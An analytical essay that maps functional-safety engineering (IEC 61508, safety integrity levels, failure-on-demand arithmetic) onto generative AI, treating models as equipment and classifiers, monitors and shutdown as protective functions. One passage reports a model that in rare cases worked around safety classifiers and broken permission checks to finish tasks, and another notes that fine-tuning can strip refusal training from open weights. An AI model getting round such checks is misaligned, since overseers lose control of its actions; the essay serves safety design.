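# Treating a generative AI model as equipment under control, with guardrails as safety functions

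## How functional safety separates hazardous equipment from its protection

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with systems that detect a dangerous condition in a machine or plant and act on it. Its central standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first edition appeared in the late 1990s and the second in 2010, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a committee draft of part of a third. Process plants, railways, nuclear stations and carmakers have their own related standards. All of this work separates the equipment that can hurt people from the systems that stop it from doing so. Engineers first study the equipment as if it had no protection, estimate how dangerous it is, and then set a reliability target for the protection they add.

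Developers of generative AI models use a similar arrangement. They train a model that can produce harmful output and then put classifiers, monitors and shutdown mechanisms around it. They could also borrow the engineers' terms and calculations, treating the model as the hazardous equipment and the safeguards as its protection. Whether this works depends on what the engineering terms mean, and most of them have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use.

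### The vessel and its valve

In a process plant, a steel vessel separates gas from liquid. The mixture flowing in would explode if it escaped into the air. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), uses a vessel of this kind as an example throughout. A control loop keeps the pressure where the operators want it. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a set value, and a valve on the outlet opens or closes a little in response.

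Suppose the outlet valve closes by mistake. Gas keeps flowing in, and the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. To prevent this, the plant has a second chain of devices with its own pressure sensor, its own logic unit and a shutdown valve on the inlet. In normal operation, this chain only monitors the pressure. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the logic unit closes the shutdown valve and stops the inflow.

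Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines the terms for this separation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, reproduces most of the definitions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted that report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table gives the definitions slightly shortened. Its entry for the control system follows Lundteigen.

| Term | Definition | In the vessel example |
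|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | Deaths, burns, a wrecked plant |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Explosive gas under pressure |
| Hazardous event | An event that may result in harm | Overpressure that bursts the vessel |
| Equipment under control (EUC) | Equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant for manufacturing, transport, medicine or other activities | The vessel and its pipes |
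| EUC control system | The system that takes signals from the process or an operator and makes the EUC run in the desired way | The pressure control loop |
| Safety function | A function meant to bring the EUC to a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event | Closing the inlet at the pressure limit |
| Safety-related system | The system that carries out the required safety functions and is meant to achieve, alone or with other measures, the integrity they need | The second sensor, the logic unit and the shutdown valve |
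| Safe state | The condition of the EUC in which the hazardous event cannot occur or its risk is tolerable | Inlet shut, pressure no longer rising |

Lundteigen stresses that the equipment under control (EUC) excludes the safety systems that protect against its hazards. Engineers add these systems after they have assessed the hazards, so an assessment that already counted on them would be circular. Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, applies the same exclusion to "EUC risk", the risk that arises from the equipment or from its interaction with its control system. Drawing the EUC's boundary takes judgement. A ship is too large to make a useful EUC, and a propeller without its engine is too small, because the engine and propeller together produce the dangerous behaviour.

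IEC 61508 treats the control system as separate and distinct from the EUC, but does not automatically count it as part of the protection. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) interprets the standard to mean that a control system may or may not be safety-related, while the EUC never is. The vessel's control loop prevents many overpressures in normal operation, but it is also the most likely cause of one, so the shutdown chain shares no sensor, logic unit or valve with it.

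Each safety function addresses one named hazardous event. The function that closes the inlet at high pressure does not protect against a slow leak from a corroded pipe, so the plant also needs gas detectors and a separate function with its own target. The safety-related system that carries out a function can include people as well as hardware and software, according to *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?*, a page of IEC text on the website of the automation company Omron. An operator who must respond to an alarm can therefore be part of the system.

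The safe state depends on the process. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?*, a forum page, quotes the process-industry standard IEC 61511, which defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". For the vessel, stopping the inflow achieves it. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, are safe only while they keep running, and others must pass through several intermediate states before they reach the final one. Where a simple safe state exists, designers can make the hardware default to it. According to NTNU, a fail-safe valve that loses electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic power moves to the position that keeps the plant safe.

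Engineers often identify hazardous events through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Specialists go through the plant drawings section by section and combine each process parameter, such as pressure, flow, temperature or level, with guidewords such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse". Considering "more pressure" at the vessel leads them to the closed outlet valve and then to the explosion. The study must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The method is laborious, but a vessel has only a handful of parameters and each can deviate in only a few ways, so a competent team has a fair chance of covering them all.

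### How much protection is enough

IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Ladkin objected that this definition made German roads safe, because German society appeared to accept the more than 5,000 deaths a year on them when he wrote. The first edition made tolerability depend on "the current values of society", which he doubted anyone could establish. The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards refers instead to the current state of the art, so tolerability depends on what engineers can achieve rather than on what people will accept.

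Neither wording gives a number, so somebody has to choose one. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often limits the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, to once in 10,000 years. For a single hazardous event that could lead to such a loss, the limit is typically ten times stricter.

Suppose that without the shutdown valve, overpressure would cause a fatal rupture of the vessel once in 10 years, and that once in 10,000 years is tolerable. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, use the word "demand" for an event to which the safety system must respond. Here each overpressure is a demand, and demands arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. A rupture now needs two things to coincide, a demand and a failure of the shutdown function to meet it:

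rupture frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

0.0001 per year = 0.1 per year × PFD

The shutdown function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) must therefore be 0.001 or lower, which means at most one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers call the reciprocal, 1,000, the risk reduction factor. The required PFD depends on the demand rate. If a second fault elsewhere in the plant also caused an overpressure once in 10 years, demands would come twice as often and the PFD would have to fall to 0.0005.

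A plant can't confirm a PFD this low by waiting for failures, because with one demand a decade, a shutdown function that just met its target would fail about once in 10,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the PFD from the failure rates of the sensor, the logic unit and the valve, which they know from large numbers of similar devices in similar service.

Several protections can share the required risk reduction. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten, the shutdown function needs a PFD of only 0.01, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Lundteigen divides a risk reduction factor of 1,000 this way, with 100 from the instrumented shutdown and 10 from the relief valve. The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives the example of two shutdown valves that both fail to close because both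 have the same undersized actuator. Multiplying the valves' separate probabilities gives a figure that is far too low when a common cause failure like this can disable both at once.

In layers of protection analysis, a common method for combining the risk reduction from each layer, engineers may credit ordinary process control with a risk reduction factor of at most ten. A higher factor would rate it above the weakest safety system that the functional safety standards recognise. If the control loop itself causes the hazard, as it does here through the outlet valve, it gets no credit.

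### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts reliability targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one target range for functions that act rarely and another for functions that act often or continuously.

| SIL | PFD, for low demand | Risk reduction factor | PFH, for high or continuous demand (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ ≤ PFD < 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁸ |
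| 3 | 10⁻⁴ ≤ PFD < 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ ≤ PFD < 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² ≤ PFD < 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁵ |

The vessel's target of 0.001 is exactly on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. It is SIL 2 according to the table, but Lundteigen uses the stricter level for borderline values, which makes the shutdown function SIL 3. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

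The PFD applies in low-demand mode, where demands arrive no more than once a year. Above that rate the function is in high-demand mode, and the measure becomes the frequency of dangerous failure per hour, or PFH. PFH also applies in continuous mode, where the function is part of normal operation, such as speed control that keeps a machine tool within safe limits. PFH is used in this mode because a hazardous event follows almost immediately when the function fails dangerously, according to course notes from NTNU. The rate of dangerous failures is then the rate of hazardous events, and there is no separate demand rate to multiply by.

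The vessel's tolerable frequency of once in 10,000 years, divided by 8,760 hours a year, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a continuously acting function with that target would also be SIL 3. In every row the PFD band equals the PFH band multiplied by 10,000 hours, a little over a year, so the two scales roughly agree for a function that faces about one demand a year. At demand rates far from that, they diverge, and using the wrong column can misstate the requirement by orders of magnitude.

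### Failures that come from wear and failures that come from mistakes

A shutdown valve can fail when it is needed because its spring has corroded. IEC 61508 calls this a random hardware failure because it results from physical degradation at a time nobody can predict. A large population of valves still fails at a fairly stable rate, which is used to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

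Suppose instead that an engineer mistakenly set the logic unit's pressure limit above the vessel's bursting pressure. The shutdown function will now fail on every overpressure, and replacing the logic unit with another that has the same setting won't help. This is a systematic failure. The standard defines it as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector that works perfectly but may never detect smoke because it is in the wrong place.

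Systematic failures are hard to express as a probability, so IEC 61508 deals with them mainly through rules about how people work. A higher SIL brings stricter requirements for specification, design, programming, review and testing, and a function must meet these requirements as well as the PFD band to have that SIL. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to failures in the field, partly because manufacturers leave them out of their published failure rates. A PFD based on those rates alone is therefore probably too low.

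Software made the problem more pressing. Code does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems because the logic was harder to inspect, a fault could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it, and anyone could introduce a new fault by changing the program. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to set conditions under which industry could use these controllers anyway.

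Failures can also be dangerous or safe. A shutdown valve that sticks open is a dangerous failure. If the valve closes when nothing is wrong, the vessel is safe but the plant loses production, which is called a spurious trip. Safety analyses pay less attention to spurious trips because the cost is mostly economic, although stopping and restarting a large plant carries some risk. Which failures are dangerous depends on what the equipment has to do. For a valve that has to open in an emergency, sticking shut is the dangerous failure.

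The shutdown valve stands open for years without moving, so it can seize without anyone noticing. Automatic diagnostics catch some faults, such as a broken wire, but not this one. Finding it takes a proof test, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, describe as a carefully planned periodic test to reveal dangerous faults that have gone undetected. Technicians simulate a high-pressure signal, check that the valve closes fully and in time, and repair whatever faults they find. The PFD depends directly on the interval between tests, because a hidden fault lasts on average for about half that interval. When operating data show a PFD worse than the target, the plant can test more often. This shortens the time a broken valve stays in service, but as Lundteigen points out, it does not make the valve more reliable. The test will also miss the mistyped pressure limit if the technicians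 check the function against the same wrong number.

### What comes before and after protective devices

Protection of this kind is the second choice. The report from the Bureau of Indian Standards lists three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority:

1. inherently safe design
2. guards and protective devices
3. information for end users

Functional safety belongs to the second step. For the vessel, the first step might mean walls thick enough to hold the highest pressure that the feed can supply. The outlet valve could then close at any time without bursting the vessel, and the shutdown function would never be needed. The third step covers operating manuals, warning signs and training. Omron's *Is IEC 61508 Relevant To Me?*, which also reproduces IEC text, likewise describes functional safety as one method among several and gives priority to design.

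The order makes sense because the measures ranked higher depend on fewer things going right when they are needed. A thick wall works without detecting anything or moving, whereas a shutdown valve has to do both. A warning sign works only if somebody reads it, understands it and acts in time. Functional safety covers only safeguards that have to act. *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, a basic guide to the standard, therefore excludes insulation that withstands high temperatures, even though it could protect against the same hazard as an active device.

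However, inherent safety has limits. Designers can keep less gas on site, store it at lower pressure or build further from houses, but the gas must remain flammable because customers use it as fuel.

### Generative models and their guardrails

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, code or other content in response to an input. The most widely used kind, the large language model, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the network to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, then adjust them using examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers. To answer a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nobody writes the rules by which it arrives at a particular answer, and the same request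 can produce different answers. When developers connect the model to tools, it works as an agent, and a bad output can then cause it to run the wrong command, browse the wrong website or send the wrong message.

Developers limit harmful output partly by changing the model and partly by adding safeguards around it. Refusal training adjusts the model's parameters so that it tends to decline certain requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller neural network, that reads the user's input, the model's output or both and estimates whether the content is dangerous. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the surrounding software blocks the exchange. A monitor follows a longer stretch of activity, such as a whole conversation or an agent's sequence of actions, and alerts a person or halts the work when something looks wrong.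 A shutdown mechanism ends the session, cuts off the agent's tools or takes the model out of service. Classifiers, monitors and shutdown mechanisms are guardrails because they operate outside the model's ordinary generation of output. A guardrail can err by letting a hazardous exchange through, and its miss rate is the share of hazardous exchanges it fails to stop. It can also err by blocking a harmless exchange, just as a shutoff valve can close during normal operation.

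## Which part of an AI product is the equipment and which part is the protection

A company that sells access to a generative model also runs the software that passes requests and answers between customers and the model, and that adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, to each conversation. It runs classifiers, monitors, customer accounts, and tools such as a web browser, and it employs staff to investigate abuse. IEC 61508 does not specify which of these parts is the equipment under control (EUC). Its definition is broad, and according to TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, an EUC can be a whole system as well as a single device. The analyst has to choose, and three choices are plausible.

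| | Model as equipment | Model as control system | Whole service as equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUC | The trained model | A robot, a plant or a computer account | The model with its servers, tools, accounts and updates |
| EUC control system | The system prompt and the software that handles requests | The model and the software that turns its output into commands | The company's routine operations |
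| Example of a hazardous event | The model gives a user a working method for making a pathogen | A robot arm crushes someone's hand, or an agent deletes a firm's records | A group spreads one attack over hundreds of accounts |
| Example of a safety function | A classifier stops the answer | A force limiter stops the arm, or a permission rule refuses the deletion | A monitor compares accounts and suspends the group |

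One advantage of treating the model as the equipment is that a developer can do it before knowing who the customers will be. But this choice fits awkwardly with IEC 61508's definition of harm, which covers only injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment. Text causes none of these until somebody acts on it, so the hazardous event has to be the delivery of the answer. Later steps, such as buying materials and doing the laboratory work, fall outside the analysis. A pressure vessel has a smaller version of this gap, since a rupture hurts people only if they are nearby. Engineers can count those people, but a developer knows little about what a reader will do.

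Treating the model as the control system fits the standards best. The scope of TR 5469 includes safety functions without AI that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. These functions can measure physical quantities or check simple facts about a computer account. A speed limiter works the same way whatever caused the model to drive too fast, and a permission rule can block a deletion without interpreting why the model attempted it. A chatbot that only answers questions controls no such equipment. Its provider cannot install a shutdown valve in a user's laboratory, even if the laboratory is counted as the equipment.

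The case for the widest boundary comes from Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They argue that complex systems can fail because analysts looked only at the equipment, or in AI only at the algorithm, and left out the people and organisations around it. They point to the distribution of updates, and to the 2024 crash of computers around the world after the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty one. However, a boundary this wide also includes the classifiers, and an EUC cannot contain its own protection. The analyst can exclude the safety functions and keep everything else, but the service is then too large to analyse in one piece. It also has no sensible single safe state, because closing the service to every customer when one of them asks about nerve agents would be disproportionate.

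Which part of a product counts as the equipment can differ between hazardous events. For a coding agent, the model is the control system when the event is the loss of a customer's database, and the equipment when the event is an answer about pathogens. IEC 61508 allows this because each safety function refers to a specific hazardous event. Within a single calculation, though, each part has to keep the same role. Suppose a bare model would give 100 dangerous answers a year and a classifier misses one in 100, which leaves one a year. If a team measures that one answer a year with the classifier running, mistakes it for the bare model's rate and multiplies it by 0.01, it counts the classifier twice and gets a result 100 times too low.

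### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells a single AI model in two forms, which is the clearest real case of equipment that its maker can separate from its protection. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

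When Anthropic launched the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it described the classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. A less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in the current version most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5.

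Anthropic can also change the protection one field at a time. In June it gave selected cyberdefenders the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and planned a second programme to give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. For everyone else, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Plant operators do something similar when they reset the limit on a shutdown function after too many spurious trips.

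Because the parts can be separated, Anthropic can test the equipment with and without some of its protection. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, the model scored 75.3% as Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The difference was much larger in the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran for the June launch, where the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so they measured the protection against ordinary requests only.

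Functional safety requires this kind of comparison, starting with the unprotected equipment. Mythos 5.1 still has some protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The second description is accurate, and the model has also been trained to decline some requests. The "helpful-only" version that Anthropic keeps for testing is closer to unprotected equipment because it has no safeguards. In one test, Anthropic measured how well this version could run an online influence campaign. It scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

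Which version gives the right starting figure depends on whether refusal training is part of the equipment or part of its protection.

### Where refusal training belongs

Refusal training is a weak example of inherently safe design, the first and preferred of the three steps for reducing risk, although it changes the model itself and needs no added device. Unlike a thick vessel wall, which works without detecting anything, the model has to detect that a request is dangerous, and it can fail when somebody rewords the request. The dangerous knowledge also stays in the model, as gas stays in the vessel. Anthropic can give outside testers versions with and without this training, and the version without it will explain things that the other refuses to. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be a better example of inherent safety.

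The ordinary pressure control loop is a closer comparison, because it leaves fewer overpressures for the shutdown function to deal with. Refusal training likewise lowers the demand rate on the classifiers. Suppose that users send 10,000 requests a year to which a helpful-only model would give a dangerous answer:

| | Dangerous answers the model would give per year | Share the classifier misses | Dangerous answers delivered per year |
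|---|---|---|---|
| Without refusal training | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| With training that declines 95% of the requests | 500 | 1% | 5 |

The training cuts the final number by a factor of 20 but does not change the classifier's reliability. The calculation assumes the classifier does as well on the 500 requests the model fails to refuse as on other requests, though these 500 are likely to be better disguised.

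TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. At Usage Level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system and either makes automatic decisions (A1) or cannot make them, as in diagnostics (A2). Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing that system, with the same division into B1 and B2. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate. At Level D, the AI is outside the safety function and does not affect it, because a sandbox or similar barrier separates the two. TR 5469 also sorts AI into technology classes by whether engineers have methods for developing it to the required standard.

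By these definitions, a model with refusal training is at Level C. The level also includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction, provided that its failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the tolerable figure were ten dangerous answers a year, the service in the table would meet it only because of the refusal training, so the training would not meet that condition. The developer would have to improve the classifier until it missed no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000, or justify relying on the training as it would for any other safety function.

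Bloomfield and Rushby found that company and national safety frameworks mostly reduced risk by adjusting the model, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and wrote that this "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". The criticism is fair when a developer relies only on such adjustments. If the product also has independent classifiers, the model's refusals can be counted as lowering the demand rate on those classifiers. This gives the training credit for reducing risk without treating it as protection.

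This credit has to be measured again for every new model. According to the Anthropic system card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved the results, so the prompt acts as part of the EUC control system. A customer who connects to the model directly with a different prompt may see a different demand rate.

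### Safeguards outside the model

A classifier is only part of a safety function. It corresponds to the vessel's pressure sensor and logic unit, and the software that withholds the answer corresponds to the valve. If that software crashes, or somebody forgets to connect it on one of the company's products, even a perfect classifier provides no protection there.

| Safeguard | Its place in the mapping | Usage level of the AI in it |
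|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The equipment, or the control system where the model runs a machine | C |
| Classifier that blocks automatically | Sensor and logic of a safety function | A1 |
| Monitor that only alerts a person | Sensor of a safety function that includes the person | A2 |
| Account ban | A measure that removes a source of future demands | None, if staff decide |
| Shutdown mechanism | The final device in a safety function, like the valve | None, if it is ordinary software |

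An account ban comes too late to block the answer that led to it, but it reduces the number of later demands from the same person, at least until that person opens another account. Bans and monitors also need records, since an attacker can spread a project over many requests that look harmless one by one. Anthropic requires customers of its most capable models to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, and cites attacks spread across many requests as one reason. A shutdown mechanism has no effect until a classifier, a monitor or a person triggers it, so its reliability depends on theirs.

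A developer would prefer to put the model at Level D, where TR 5469 lets engineers apply existing risk-reduction methods whatever kind of AI is behind the barrier. A language model rarely qualifies. The classifier reads the model's output, so the model affects how hard the classifier's task is, and an agent with computer access may be able to reach the safeguards themselves. Unlike gas behind a shutdown valve, a model can also work around a safeguard in order to finish a task. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These and a few similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

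### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic can attach different safeguards to one model because it keeps the model's parameters, also called weights, on servers that it or its cloud partners control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and decide whether to run a classifier alongside it. The developer may include a good classifier with the download, but the model works just as well without it.

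Protection outside the model therefore doesn't stop an operator who wants the dangerous answers. In the example with 10,000 dangerous requests a year, leaving out the classifier raises the number of dangerous answers from 5 to 500. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but the operator can weaken them by training the model further, which raises the number towards 10,000. The developer can't ban such an operator, watch the conversations or shut the model down.

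The distinction between equipment and protection still applies when a developer publishes a model's weights. A manufacturer can sell a pressure vessel without a shutdown system and leave the buyer to fit one. That arrangement works because the buyer doesn't want an explosion and inspectors can visit the plant. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is in much the same position as the plant owner. It can add classifiers and permission rules, and it has good reason to maintain them. A person who downloads the model to develop a weapon has no good reason to maintain safeguards. The developer should therefore calculate the risk from that person without counting any risk reduction from safeguards that can be removed.

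Keeping the weights private does not fully remove the problem. A competitor can send a model large numbers of requests and train a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it uses classifiers to detect distillation partly because near-copies could be released without suitable safeguards. In the mapping, the leak of the equipment's abilities is then a separate hazardous event, and these classifiers are its safety function.

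### A robot with a language model in control

The alternative of treating the model as the control system has a worked example in Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. A caregiver tells a service robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and leave people alone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan. The robot is the equipment, and three layers of checks outside the model's weights protect the residents:

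1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot takes in any information about its surroundings. It rejects a plan that omits the water, enters a room during rest hours without permission, or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
2. The operational layer compares the state of the building with the conditions in which the robot has approval to work. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for the dim corridor to Room 12.
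3. The functional layer acts while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of the arm as it hands over a glass.

If someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports this upwards and the model makes a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guardrail could do all this, because each check needs information that does not exist at the previous stage. Nobody can tell from a written plan whether a resident will step into the corridor. The argument is convincing for machines that move among people, but weaker for a chatbot, where a classifier applied to the request and the answer has access to everything that happens inside the product.

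They also show how to combine the layers' reliabilities. Write U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional layers each do their job. Then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given O and U)

If each factor were 0.99, the result would be about 0.97, or three unsafe runs in 100. Each factor takes account of the layers before it, so the formula does not assume that the layers fail independently. However, the data needed to use the formula is missing. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative probabilities for the robot and explain why real ones are hard to get: the same instruction can produce different plans, each step depends on the steps before it, and a new version of the model invalidates the old estimates.

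Of the three layers, the functional one is most like the vessel's shutdown chain. It measures distance and force, and it can stop the arm without interpreting the caregiver's instruction. It also best matches what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Engineers normally trust critical software because they understand how it works, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. Testing one from outside, for instance by paying people to attack it, gives very low confidence by aviation standards. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore accept weak assurance for the model and surround it with strongly assured guards, which are simpler components that check its behaviour as it runs.

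Such a guard is practical when checking a result is easier than producing it. Operators can judge the state of a nuclear reactor's core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of what is happening inside. They can judge the state of a robot arm from its speed and force. No similar set of measurements separates a dangerous chemistry answer from a harmless one, so developers use another language model or a smaller neural network as the guard, which is also weakly assured, like the model it guards.

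### Hazards that depend on the use

Another advantage of the care home robot over a general-purpose model is that somebody knows where it will work. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as essential, because hazards lie in a system's environment and not in its mechanism. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The same altitude-control code could be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another.

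In traditional safety engineering, engineers first describe the environment and state what the system must do in it. They then look for hazards in the combination of the two, write safety requirements, and check that these cover all the hazards before they specify and build the system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model can do almost none of the early steps, because the same model may end up in a law office, a chemical plant or a school. The companies that build applications for those settings have to do the hazard analysis. If this is right, an analyst who treats the model alone as the equipment will not have a complete list of hazardous events, and any event missing from the list will get no safety function.

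The missing steps are also where experienced industries go wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, software-related crashes of modern aircraft came from safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and none came from software that failed to meet its requirements. For example, before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the safety work had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the automatic system push the nose down.

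As a partial solution, Bloomfield and Rushby propose analysing selected uses instead of all of them. Nuclear engineers do this with design basis events, the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. AI companies took a similar approach in the commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic outcomes. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody explained how the companies picked these cases. They also want to include representative everyday uses, because a small risk can become intolerable at a large enough scale. If one conversation in a million seriously harms someone, a service with a billion conversations a day seriously harms 1,000 people a day.

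Worst-case analysis also covers fewer events for a language model than for a power station. A sea wall high enough for the largest tsunami stops all the smaller ones too, but a classifier that catches every question about nerve agents does nothing against fraud or bad medical advice. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that anyone can list enough events to cover AI adequately.

Still, functional safety can begin with an incomplete list of hazards. A developer can name several events that would be severe wherever the model is used. Fable's classifiers, for example, cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and distillation. For those events, the developer can treat the model as the equipment, estimate a demand rate and set a target. A hospital that uses the same model to summarise patient records must itself identify the hazards of a wrong summary, and Fable's safeguards don't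 show that anyone has looked for them.

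## Whether a hazard that comes from competence fits the model

When a classifier stops a working method for making a pathogen, it stops a correct answer. A weak model asked the same question would give muddled steps that fail in the laboratory, and nobody would need protection from it. This suggests an objection to treating a model as equipment under control at all:

1. Functional safety deals with hazards that come from malfunction.
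2. A capable model does the most harm when it works well.
3. Therefore, functional safety does not apply to the most serious harm from a capable model.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the second is mostly true. Some harm comes from mistakes, as when a model tells a patient the wrong dose or an agent deletes the wrong records. But when someone asks for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, a better answer does more harm. A developer might say that a model trained to refuse has malfunctioned when it gives such an answer, but that is a failure of the refusal training. The helpful-only version, which has no such training, gives the same answer while working exactly as its developer intended. The objection therefore depends on whether the first premise is true.

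### Malfunction in three standards

IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and does not mention malfunction, so the equipment can be dangerous for any reason. The word "functional" in "functional safety" refers to the protection. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, functional safety is the part of overall safety that "depends on the correct functioning" of safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures.

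Malfunction still matters under IEC 61508, because protection can fail. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a light barrier that shuts a machine down. Engineers apply the standard to address the ways the barrier might go wrong, such as failing to stop the machine or stopping it at a dangerous moment.

The pressure vessel makes the first premise look more plausible than it is, because the overpressure there began with a valve that closed by mistake. A power press can injure someone without any fault. It shapes sheet metal by driving a heavy ram onto it, and the operator reaches under the ram to place each sheet. If the ram comes down while a hand is there, it crushes the hand with the force it was built to apply to the metal. The press therefore has a guard, such as a light curtain, a row of light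 beams across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, the logic unit stops the ram. If the ram takes 0.2 seconds to stop and a hand moves at 2 metres a second, the curtain has to be at least 0.4 metres from the ram, regardless of why the ram was moving.

The first premise is true of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item, meaning the vehicle system under study, according to a Korean glossary, *ISO 26262 용어*. A note limits this definition to ISO 26262 and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general one. The scope statement, in a copy from BSI, the British standards body, also excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems such as brakes and adaptive cruise control. An engineer who learned functional safety from cars could easily believe that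 the whole discipline is about malfunction.

This limit became a problem when cars began to steer and brake using cameras and complex software. An emergency braking system can have no faults in its hardware or code and still fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases, and explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The newer standard deals with "functional insufficiencies", where the specification is inadequate or the system performs less well than safety requires. It describes these problems as especially relevant to machine learning.

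Even ISO 21448 does not cover a competent answer to a malicious request. A model that gives a working method for making a pathogen has not performed poorly. Its specification might count as inadequate, because the developer did not specify who may receive the method, but the standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, as well as cybersecurity threats. The only misuse it covers is reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

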